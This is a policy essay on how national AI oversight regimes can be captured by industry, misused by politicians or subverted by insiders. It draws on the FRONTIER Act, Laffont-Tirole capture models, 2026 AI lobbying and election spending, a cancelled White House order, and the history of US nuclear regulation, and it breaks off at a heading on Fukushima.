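# How national AI oversight can be captured or subverted, and the safeguards against it

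## What a national oversight regime controls and how it can go wrong

An AI oversight regime is the set of laws, bodies and technical systems through which a country monitors and restricts the development and use of artificial intelligence. Current proposals concentrate on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at least about as capable as the best in existence. Overseeing these models nationally means giving somebody the power to demand information from developers, test what they build and, in some cases, stop them. However, the companies under oversight may steer the regulator, political leaders may use it against their critics, and people with access to its files and systems may exploit that access for their own purposes.

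A developer makes a frontier model by running a learning procedure over an enormous body of data, usually on thousands of specialised chips. The computing power this takes is called compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the easiest ingredient for a government to regulate, because anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models, whereas chips are physical objects that few companies can make. The paper estimates that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of the high-end chips produced in 2022, so a rule about them need not affect ordinary computers. Lawmakers often decide which models to cover by the number of operations in a training run. A common threshold is 10²⁶ operations, which would have cost a developer at least $100 million at the cloud prices of early 2024.

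There are two arguments for overseeing AI nationally rather than state by state. First, if one state imposes strict rules, a developer can train its model in another and still sell it everywhere. Second, a single project may be enough to cause serious harm. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would cover incidents with 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If one careless developer could cause such an incident, rules that reach nine developers out of ten may leave most of the danger in place. Taken strictly, both arguments also apply between countries, since a developer can move abroad.

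Cost gives companies a further reason of their own. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites the trade group's count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. This supports uniform rules more than complete coverage, and a national law can provide one without the other. A revision of the FRONTIER Act announced in November 2026 would let state laws that are more protective remain in force alongside the national one, so rules could still differ between states.

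### The five functions

A national oversight regime collects information, tests models, sets thresholds, decides on access or release, and enforces its rules. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act is a useful example because it is short and touches on all five functions, though it is only a bill and its sponsors are rewriting it.

The power to collect information can be abused, even though it looks the mildest. The bill would make large developers register, publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). An official who reads these filings learns things that would be valuable to a company's competitors. Sastry and colleagues pointed out that some of the details regulators want are secret even inside the laboratories, and that a central store of them attracts bad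 actors. A politician could also use the store to find out which customers a disfavoured company serves. The company may never notice such misuse, because it doesn't require issuing an order.

For testing, the bill relies on independent verification organisations, private bodies that audit developers under a government licence. Each of the largest developers would have to hire one and give it access to unredacted records at any time. The auditor would then judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Because this standard leaves so much to the auditor's judgment, an auditor who wants to keep a client can decide that the benefits outweigh the risk, and one under pressure from a minister can keep asking for more tests. A dishonest auditor can also sell the test findings, including ways to make a model do dangerous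 things.

Thresholds determine which developers the rules cover. Under the bill, an Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, and each increase would release some developer from its duties. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, and one described industry attempts to raise the compute threshold in the European Union's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. A government could do the same for an ally, and the new threshold would look neutral. Lowering a threshold to catch a critic or a new competitor would need another legal basis, since the bill authorizes the Under Secretary only to increase thresholds.

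Decisions on access and release have the largest financial stakes. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, but it would not require permission before a release. Other regimes make the decision before release, through a licence or through de facto licensing, meaning government approval that no law requires but that companies dare not go without; the American release controls of 2026 are the main current example. Whoever decides can trade approval for a cheap government contract, a donation, or a change in how the model answers questions about the president. Delaying approval often gives as much leverage as refusing it, because a frontier model loses its lead quickly.

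The bill sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaches of the reporting and auditing duties, and up to $10 million for defying an emergency order. An enforcer could use fines this large to punish a critic without inventing a violation, by pursuing the critic for a lapse that every company commits and leaving the others alone.

Release decisions and shutdown orders are control points, meaning single decisions that can permit or stop an activity. These decisions depend on information, tests and thresholds, so someone who controls a test result can determine whether a system is released without formally making the decision.

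### Three routes, and three things that resemble them

Industry capture means that regulated companies steer the regulator away from the public interest and towards their own. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets a demanding standard of proof for it. Someone alleging capture should define the public interest in a way that others could show to be wrong, demonstrate that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused part of the shift. A rule that profits a company is weak evidence of capture, because drift, coincidence or a mistake could produce the same result.

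Defining the public interest is the hard part for AI. In 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues, experts named 14 different goals for regulating general-purpose AI. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the statute as the standard, so that capture means pulling policy away from what the legislature intended. This seems the most workable answer, but it doesn't help where officials act without a statute or under one with vague aims.

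Political misuse occurs when those who govern use oversight powers to reward allies, punish critics or stay in office. An order given for one of these purposes is misuse even if the person giving it has the legal right to do so. A government that openly changes its AI policy has not misused its powers merely because the change ruins a company's plans.

Insider subversion occurs when someone with authorised access to the regime uses that access for a purpose the regime forbids. For example, a tester might alter a score, or an analyst might copy a filing for a foreign intelligence service. This can happen without their superiors' knowledge. An intruder who steals an employee's password can do much the same damage from outside.

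Honest error, lack of staff and lawful lobbying can each produce the same decisions as these abuses. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese notes in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* that laziness, shortsightedness and incompetence also yield policies that favour some interests over others. Lobbying is often useful and easy to observe, but its influence cannot be observed, because that would require knowing what the regulator would have done without it.

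### One refusal, several explanations

A hypothetical case shows the limits of these definitions. A country requires approval before a frontier model's release. A developer, Halden, applies, and the oversight office refuses, saying that the model gave the office's testers practical help with making a pathogen. A larger competitor already sells a similar model and has written to the office about Halden. Halden's founder has publicly mocked the head of government. The office has four testers and eleven applications to review. Each of these facts could help explain the refusal, but none is enough to show whether the office was captured or subverted.

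| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Sound refusal | Outside testers rerun the test on the same version of the model and get the same dangerous help |
| Honest error | The rerun gives a different result, the mistake has a visible cause, and the office corrects it when told |
| Lack of staff | Work records show skipped or shortened tests, and other applicants met the same treatment |
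| Lawful lobbying | The competitor's letter is on file, and the office checked its claims before relying on them |
| Industry capture | Over many applications the tests moved towards what suits the competitor and away from the statute, after the competitor pressed for it |
| Political misuse | Messages from the leader's staff came before the refusal, and critics fare worse than allies with similar test results |
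| Insider subversion | System logs show that one employee changed the result, without the knowledge of those who signed the refusal |

Rerunning the test is the obvious first step, but it can't rule out political misuse. If the model really is dangerous, the competitor's letter did not lead to capture, however selfish the competitor's motives, because the definition that Wei and colleagues use requires an outcome against the public interest. Political misuse depends on purpose. If the leader's staff ordered the refusal out of spite before anyone had seen a test result, they misused the power even though the refusal was right.

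A single refusal cannot establish industry capture, because Carpenter and Moss reserve the word for regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest", which takes a run of decisions to show. One email or log entry might be enough to expose a political order or a tampering employee. The routes can also overlap. If the competitor bribed the tester, an insider subverted the regime on a company's behalf, and describing this only as industry capture or only as insider subversion would leave out half of the problem.

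The office under suspicion holds almost everything in the table's right-hand column. If that office did not keep the tested version of the model, the raw outputs and a dated record of who contacted whom, Halden could not prove any of these explanations.

### The central difficulty

Better people would help with some of this. But there is a difficulty that does not depend on who holds office, and it goes roughly as follows:

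1. Effective oversight needs control points, because some developers will not stop when asked.
2. Control points are worth seizing, because they decide who may build and sell a very valuable technology.
3. The further a control point reaches and the more reliably it works, the more it is worth.
4. So a more effective regime is a greater prize.

The need for control points is strongest for the worst harms. Fines and lawsuits may be enough where a company can pay for the damage afterwards. Sastry and colleagues would reserve compute-based controls for harms too large for anyone to compensate for. A regime limited in this way is a less attractive target for capture than one that can veto every product.

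Many sources agree that control points are worth seizing. *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* repeats a classic description of state power as a "potential resource or threat to every industry". *Both eyes open* (2023), which proposes a market of competing private regulators, concedes that if being first to market is valuable enough, companies may be able to offer a regulator more for approval than the government offers for honesty. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side, observing that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to shut out competitors, but it adds that many other interests would try to sway a central AI regulator. Control points may therefore attract people other than the companies that capture theory usually focuses on.

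Although a stronger regime could be more tempting to seize, it could also be harder to seize if its designers spend enough on protecting it. A country would not avoid the problem by having no regime, because private control points already exist. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, and that Nvidia accounted for 83 per cent of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026. A government that wants to seize one of these control points may only need to pressure a few executives.

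In February 2024, Sastry, Heim and their co-authors gave an early warning that governments could use control over compute to "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes". Their account is now dated, since they wrote when AI research was "largely unregulated" and offered many of their mechanisms as sketches. They listed technical dangers, such as a remote kill switch that an attacker might operate, and political ones, including capture by corporations and the suppression of dissent. They based the political warnings on the general record of centralised power because they had no AI regime to study. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, their summary of the work, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues were blunter about officials, who "could see increased opportunities for corrupt or power-seeking behaviour". They also told readers that suspicion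 of the paper was healthy, since several of its 19 authors worked at OpenAI. That is less of a concern here, because the warning covers companies as well as governments. The dangers would be greater under proposals to gather frontier development into a single national project.

Most safeguards don't remove the powers that make an oversight regime worth capturing. They aim to prevent whoever holds a control point from using it alone and in secret, an ability that the argument about capture takes for granted. To prevent one party from acting alone, Sastry and colleagues sketched a design for chips that would begin a large training run only after several parties had signed for it cryptographically, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorised person to unlock them. They also recognised that every party with a veto could block useful work.

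The FRONTIER Act's safeguards on emergency orders would mainly make misuse harder to hide. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce would have to state the basis for each order, send it to Congress, and justify it at a hearing if the developer requested one. A court could review the result. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days, and a final order after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. But the Secretary alone would still decide whether to issue an order, and would also appoint the Under Secretary in charge of licensing the auditors. A Secretary intent on misusing this power could halt a company's model for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination that nobody else had to approve.

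## How the regulated industry captures its regulator

The standard account of industry capture goes back to the economist George Stigler (1971), who argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. He rejected the idea that governments regulate only to correct market failures such as monopoly and pollution. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that he never used the term "regulatory capture" in the article, although hardly anyone now discusses capture without citing it.

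Stigler's argument depends on who has a reason to organise. Suppose a rule earns four companies an extra $200 million a year and costs 100 million households $2 each. Each company gains $50 million, which pays for many lobbyists, and four companies can easily agree on how to split the cost. A household would spend more than $2 worth of time finding out about the rule, and would do better to let other households fight it. So the people writing the rule hear mostly from the companies. Stigler's examples were weight limits for trucks and occupational licences, and Carpenter and Moss note that legislatures, rather than agencies, wrote most of those rules.

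The dispersed public is even weaker in the case of AI, because the harm from a lax safety rule is an accident that may never happen, and the people it would hurt don't know who they are. But the simple version of the theory also assumes that an industry has one interest and that the public isn't paying attention, and neither assumption fit the AI politics of 2026 well.

### The price of an honest agency

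Stigler's argument doesn't explain why a legislature that wants the public to do well would tolerate an agency that serves the industry. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, working paper 1988, journal article 1991) argues that this happens because the agency knows things the legislature doesn't.

In their model, only the company, a monopoly, knows whether it can produce cheaply. Because the legislature doesn't know, it has to pay enough to cover an expensive producer's costs, so a cheap producer can pretend to be an expensive one and keep the difference. The agency investigates and sometimes finds proof that the company is a cheap producer. It can't forge proof, but it can either show the legislature what it found or say that it found nothing, as the company would prefer.

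The same reasoning applies to an office that tests AI models:

1. The testers find that a new model gives real help with cyberattacks. Keeping this from whoever decides on the release is worth some amount, V, to the developer.
2. The developer will therefore spend up to V on keeping it hidden.
3. Some of that spending goes to waste. To give an official a benefit worth 1, the developer must spend 1 + λ, where λ is the transfer cost. It reflects the risk of prosecution, and the fact that an official would rather have the money than the dinner it paid for.
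4. The official can therefore gain at most V / (1 + λ) from staying silent.
5. The official will disclose the finding if the reward for doing so, R, is at least that large: R ≥ V / (1 + λ).

If hiding the result is worth 100 to the developer and the transfer cost is 0.25 per unit delivered, the reward must be at least 100 / 1.25 = 80. If the reward were only 70, the developer could offer the official 75, spend 93.75 to deliver it, and still gain 6.25. Matching a reward of 80 would cost the developer the full 100.

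A government can act on any of the inequality's three terms. It can pay more for disclosure, make side payments costlier, or reduce what the company would gain from silence.

| Situation | Value of hiding the result (V) | Transfer cost (λ) | Reward needed (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 0.25 | 80 |
| Side payments made costlier | 100 | 1 | 50 |
| Less at stake | 40 | 0.25 | 32 |
| Both changes | 40 | 1 | 20 |

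Rewarding disclosure is the most direct remedy but probably the least useful for frontier AI. If the units are millions of dollars, the reward would be $80 million, and no government is going to pay a tester that much for an honest report. A government can offer promotion and job security instead, but these are worth much less. A reward for bad news also tempts testers to exaggerate. Laffont and Tirole avoid this problem by assuming that nobody can forge the proof, whereas finding that a model gives "real help" to attackers involves a good deal of judgment.

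Gift bans, published meeting records and waiting periods before an official may join a company all make it harder for companies to reward officials for favorable treatment. Laffont and Tirole mention that restrictions on later employment have a drawback, because managers who know an industry are scarce. Some of them would presumably refuse a government job that limited where they could work next.

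Laffont and Tirole put most weight on reducing what a company can gain from capturing its regulator. In their model, the legislature offers the company a contract closer to plain reimbursement of its costs, so that a low-cost producer gains less by pretending to be a high-cost one. The legislature accepts that the company will then try less hard to cut costs. An AI regulator could similarly make a bad test result less expensive for the developer, for example by restricting the dangerous function and letting the rest of the model go on sale. That would be a poor choice if the danger came from the model as a whole.

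In one version of the model, a rival pressure group adds to the company's influence instead of cancelling it out. Environmentalists want the company to produce less and the company wants to hide its low costs, so both benefit when the legislature is badly informed. The company therefore earns more when the environmentalists are better organised. This result fails if the legislature can do without the company's product and shut the company down, but it is still a reason not to assume that opposed lobbies balance each other.

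The model's largest simplification is its assumption that the legislature wants only the public good. Laffont and Tirole acknowledge that this isn't true and describe their study of the agency's politics as a first step.

### Capture without payment

"Payment" in the model covers more than cash. Laffont and Tirole describe bribes as possible but uncommon, and list other things an industry can offer: future jobs, friendship, donations to the politicians who oversee the agency, and silence about the agency's mistakes. Some kinds of capture don't require an exchange.

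An agency may depend on the industry for information. Testing a frontier model takes people, compute and time, and the developer has usually run its own tests already. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, ask whether the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing body, could review every model that might queue up in a 90-day window. They cite a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. Even if everyone is honest, an agency that can't keep up will be inclined to accept the developer's results and work from the developer's list of risks.

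Whoever holds the data also has an advantage in technical arguments. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that debating AI companies on engineering details was like debating the military on its own statistics: "it feels like you're just losing." Companies can also decide what to disclose. Another interviewee complained that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, at a time when others in the industry still released such information.

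Officials who deal with an industry every day may come to see its problems as the industry does. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture, and it is harder to identify than other kinds of capture. In an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to take "the business and railroad view of things" as it grew older. Scholars have cited the letter ever since, but Carpenter and Moss object that it records only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected. In AI, the industry's outlook seems to spread through prestige. Wei's interviewees described politicians who wanted to be near "the cool tech CEO", and executives who told them that the people building AI understand it and so aren't afraid of it.

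The prospect of a job in industry can influence officials long before they leave government. Laffont and Tirole quote a former US Assistant Secretary of Defense as saying that procurement officers could damage their chances of a second career by being too strict with contractors. No company has to promise anything, because an officer can work out which decisions a future employer would remember. Two of the experts Wei interviewed independently raised the case of Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. The experts disagreed about how much such moves mattered in early 2024, though several expected more of them once governments had rules to enforce.

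### What would prove it

Claims of capture often skip the last part of Carpenter and Moss's standard, showing that the industry deliberately helped to cause the shift in policy. They write that if a son quarrelled bitterly with his father days before the father was murdered, investigators would take an interest in the son, but no court should convict him on the quarrel alone.

Stigler's much looser rule was that researchers should infer a law's purpose from its effects, by looking at who gained. The economist Roger Noll replied that all regulation moves money around, so researchers who look for winners will always find some.

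The stricter standard is very hard to meet. Carpenter and Moss think the closest American case may be the Civil Aeronautics Board, the abolished agency that controlled which airlines could enter the market, but even there they find the airlines' role hard to prove. They concede that their approach may miss real cases. That is reasonable for a historian, but a legislature designing a new AI office can guard against capture without having to prove anyone responsible for it.

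In Stigler's account, a captured regulator keeps competitors out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced, as critics said of the US offshore drilling regulator after the 2010 Gulf oil spill. They judge that industries now probably push to shrink regulation considerably more often than to expand it. National authority can itself be used to weaken rules. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the institutions they supervised. A national AI law that overrides stricter state laws could have a similar effect if the national regulator then did little.

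The right response to capture depends on how severe it is. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than with none, and strong if the public would be better off abolishing or replacing it. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common. If they are right, evidence of industry influence over an AI regulator would usually be a reason to repair the regulator.

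### Three studies of AI policy

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American experts from government, universities and civil society. They approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up as an important channel in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and the selective release of information in 9. Most interviewees feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought legal barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run could cost a billion dollars.

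The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible mechanisms before asking which were most relevant, so the counts partly reflect what was in the table. The sample was also small and not random, and interviews can't establish what a law would have said without the lobbying. Most interviewees did not think US AI policy was captured at the time.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew 27 patterns of corporate capture from earlier literature and media reports, then looked for them in 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in the United Kingdom, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The most common involved narratives, such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and breaches or contentious interpretations of existing laws, such as those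 on copyright and privacy.

These figures show that journalists often reported such behaviour around those events. They don't show how often it happened, because articles capture public statements far better than private calls. Nor do they show that it worked. Someone who says that regulation stifles innovation may believe it, and may be right about a particular rule. A company that breaks copyright law may not have influenced any regulator. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, most of this is evidence that companies acted, but it doesn't show that policy shifted or that the shift was linked to their actions.

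A company could in principle bury an agency in more technical material than its staff can read, but there is some reason to think this isn't the main problem. Only one of Wei's interviewees mentioned it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collected the public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information concerning AI, and kept 2,664 after removing short and duplicate ones. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence than others. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law.

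Still, citations measure what people submitted, and the study didn't measure which comments officials believed. It also excluded reports attached to comments as supplements, and it couldn't count private meetings, which leave no comment. In an analysis of 854 federal rules that the study mentions, about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text, so a comment that an agency discusses may have had no effect.

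### Lobbying and election money

Spending records are more precise than interviews but cover less. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly as much as in earlier years. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, the most of any large technology company. These totals include lobbying on other subjects, such as data centres and antitrust, so only part of the money concerns the oversight of models.

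Election spending has been much larger. Leading the Future, which favours lighter regulation, is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It raised $50.3 million in 2025, according to NOTUS. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million. In a filing with the Federal Election Commission, Leading the Future (2026) reported raising another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026.

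A rival network, Public First, says it wants tighter rules than Leading the Future does. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from commission records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. Of this, they spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing one congressional candidate in New York, Alex Bores.

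So different parts of the industry were spending money against each other. This fits badly with a theory in which one industry buys one set of rules, and it makes outright capture by a united industry less likely. But it is not entirely reassuring, because AI executives and investors were paying for both sides of an argument about how to govern AI companies.

The spending also achieved less than one might expect. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election, and campaign-finance observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost in November. Voters were evidently paying more attention than the households in Stigler's theory.

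Election results can't settle the matter, though, because money can work as a threat. Carpenter and Moss mention models in which a regulator wants to serve the public but fears political or legal retaliation. A legislator who saw $21.3 million spent on one primary might drop a bill, and that would not appear in any spending record or vote count.

### The cancelled signing of 21 May 2026

On 20 May 2026 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch President Trump sign an executive order the next afternoon. About three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already flying in, the White House cancelled it. Frazier and Rozenshtein write that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the president's AI adviser until late March, had called Trump that morning. One official said that Sacks called "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed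 it".

Anthropic's Mythos model, whose hacking abilities exceeded those of any earlier model, had prompted the draft order. Most of the draft dealt with the government's own cyber defences. It would also have set up a voluntary process for developers to give security agencies access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. The National Security Agency would have led the classified tests that determined which models the process covered. One clause stated that nothing in the section authorised mandatory licensing.

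Officials had negotiated the text of the executive order for weeks. According to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Sacks had attended briefings on it that week and reportedly said he would not oppose the testing framework. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop advanced models, made similar calls to the president. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favoured the voluntary process. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

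It certainly looks like capture. Carpenter and Moss's standard gives a more mixed result.

Their demand for a testable account of the public interest is already hard to meet, because no statute set the goal. One possible account is that the public is safer if government experts examine a model like Mythos before criminals can use it. This claim would fail if the experts found nothing that the developer had missed, or if the delay did more harm than the findings prevented. Frazier and Rozenshtein think the security benefits outweighed the drawbacks but accept that reasonable people can disagree. Kahn cites a poll in which 79 per cent of Republican voters favoured government testing before release. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published the poll, and it measured what voters wanted in general, not whether this order would have worked.

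Policy plainly shifted towards what Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks wanted and away from what two of the leading developers had said they supported, so it is somewhat inaccurate to call this a shift towards "the industry". The shift was also brief, at least on the surface, since the White House released a version of the order on 2 June.

The evidence is strongest on action. Several people with interests in AI companies made deliberate last-minute calls, and the president changed course within hours. But the accounts of those calls come from press reports and unnamed officials, and one source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation", so he may have needed little persuading. The evidence on intent is weaker. For Carpenter and Moss, capture requires that the industry knowingly pushed policy away from the public interest, and Sacks gave a public-interest reason.

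This is good evidence that a few well-connected people could stop a policy outside the normal process. It doesn't prove capture, which requires a repeated pattern. The decision also came from an elected president, and Carpenter and Moss think deregulation through elected officials is less likely to count as capture than an agency's quiet retreat. A comparison of the May and June texts and a record of who contacted the White House before other AI decisions would make the case for capture much stronger or much weaker.

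The episode also shows a limit of Laffont and Tirole's remedies. Their model assumes that the person at the top is on the public's side, and in this case the calls went straight to the president. Nobody hid a test result from him or had to bribe an agency, so paying CAISI's testers more for candour would have changed nothing.

### Two replies from the industry's side

Regulators who kept companies at a distance to prevent capture would know too little. Wei and colleagues call industry participation essential to policymaking. One of their interviewees recalled a congressional hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials, who offered "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that suited the company. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.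 A regulator who refused such help would write worse rules, some of which would make the public less safe.

Regulators do need contact with companies, but that doesn't justify letting companies be their only source of information. Some of the knowledge regulators lack already exists inside government. Kahn notes that CAISI's experts may lack the classified information and advanced cyber skills that other agencies have. Wei and colleagues recommend public computing resources and full funding for the standards institute that houses CAISI, along with independent money for universities and think tanks. A regulator that can rerun a company's test can listen to the company with much less risk. Building this capacity is expensive, and the government would have to compete with AI companies for the same staff.

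Sacks argued that voluntary review would act as de facto licensing and slow down releases, and that a future administration could easily make it compulsory. His business interests don't make this argument wrong. The no-licensing clause was only as durable as the order containing it, which a later president could have replaced unilaterally. Frazier and Rozenshtein concede that a secret benchmark, combined with official influence over which "trusted partners" get early access, would give the government a way to favor some companies over others.

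A recent example also supported his case. According to press reports that Kahn cites, the White House had already blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, on national security grounds and without any formal licensing system. But the same example counts against cancelling the order, since officials had used this power before there was any order to sign. Frazier and Rozenshtein quote the former White House adviser Dean Ball, who called government by such back channels "opaque and essentially lawless". If Sacks feared that officials would make a voluntary process compulsory, the better protection would have been a statute limiting what they could demand, which no later president could revoke alone.

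## What happened in nuclear power, offshore drilling and aviation

Proving that an industry has captured its regulator requires a long record of decisions and some evidence of why officials made them. AI regulators are too new to provide either. Regulators of nuclear power, offshore drilling and aviation have been making decisions for decades, and after their worst failures, official inquiries obtained emails, test results and testimony that outsiders almost never see.

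### Nuclear power in the United States

From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power in the United States and regulated its safety. According to the *History* published by its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency tried to protect the public without imposing requirements heavy enough to hold back the industry's growth. Carpenter suggests judging capture against the statute, and by that standard this is hard to call capture, because Congress had asked for exactly this balance. Companies didn't need to win the agency over, because its own success already depended on theirs.

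The public lost confidence in the Atomic Energy Commission before any large reactor had failed. In the early 1970s, small-scale tests raised doubts about whether emergency cooling water would reach an overheating core, and at long public hearings critics found that some of the commission's engineers shared those doubts. President Gerald Ford signed the law splitting the commission on 11 October 1974. According to *Atomic Fission*, the official history of the split (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a separate energy research agency both opened on 19 January 1975. The research agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

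The split didn't change attitudes straight away. In March 1979 a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and the presidential commission that investigated found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC. The NRC had inherited the old agency's regulatory staff, which may help explain this. After the accident, the NRC tightened its rules, and over the following decades people in the industry came to complain that it was too cautious.

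President Trump took up that complaint in an executive order of 23 May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). It contrasts the 133 completed reactors that the government authorised between 1954 and 1978 with the two authorised since then that have entered commercial operation. The comparison is limited evidence against the NRC, because the agency licensed 14 large new reactors between 2012 and 2018 and the companies finished only two. Something other than the lack of a licence prevented the completion of the other 12. Slow reviews could still have raised costs or discouraged companies from applying.

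The order required the NRC to rewrite its regulations wholesale within 18 months. It also gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and one year to decide whether an old one could keep operating, and enforced these limits by capping the hourly fees that the NRC charges applicants. It called for staff cuts, though teams that license new reactors could grow. The NRC had to shrink its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts, to the legal minimum. It also had to work on the new rules with the White House budget office and a team from the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting programme.

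In June 2025 Trump removed Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, without stating a cause. Hanson's term ran until 2029, and he said the removal was contrary to existing law. However the courts rule on such removals, the remaining commissioners had reason to think they could lose their jobs by displeasing the president.

In a letter of 18 September 2026 to the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents in the rewrite. An expert told Martucci (2026, *A ‘wholesale revision’ of US nuclear rules is on the table*) that this was probably the NRC's busiest period since the industry's early days. The order set a deadline of February 2026 for publishing every proposal, but the NRC published a 553-page proposal to overhaul reactor licensing around the start of July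 (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*) and another of 339 pages in September.

The proposal on radiation, published on 15 July 2026, worried the senators most. Current rules are based on a model in which any dose of radiation adds some risk, in proportion to its size. They therefore require operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limit. The NRC proposed to replace that requirement with fixed thresholds. The executive order had already declared the model unsound and told the NRC to reconsider it. The NRC may have good scientific reasons for its proposal, but a reader can't easily tell whether its scientists reached the conclusion themselves or were given it. The senators asked for the technical basis of every change and all written objections from NRC staff.

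One rule partly revives the pre-1974 arrangement. The order told the NRC not to revisit risks that the Department of Energy or the military had already dealt with in testing a reactor design. Because the Department of Energy succeeded the promotional half of the old agency, a promoter would again have done part of the safety review. The final rule is more cautious. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants may submit this test data, but they must still show that they comply with NRC requirements and identify any difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

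Two more rules followed within a month. One speeds up contested hearings, in which members of the public challenge an application. These often took years, and most should now finish in about one year. They will start before NRC staff finish their technical review, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). That saves months, but challengers will have to argue before they can read the staff's conclusions. The other rule has the expert committee concentrate on novel or safety-significant questions, a change its chairman supported, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

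The 1974 separation survives in law, and the NRC must still make its own finding on the safety of each commercial reactor. There is little sign that companies secretly arranged the changes. An elected president ordered them in public, and Congress had already told the NRC in a 2024 act not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. But outside experts will examine fewer applications, and all reviewers will have less time. If this is a mistake, the accident record may not show it for decades, because serious reactor accidents are rare.

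### Japan and Fukushima

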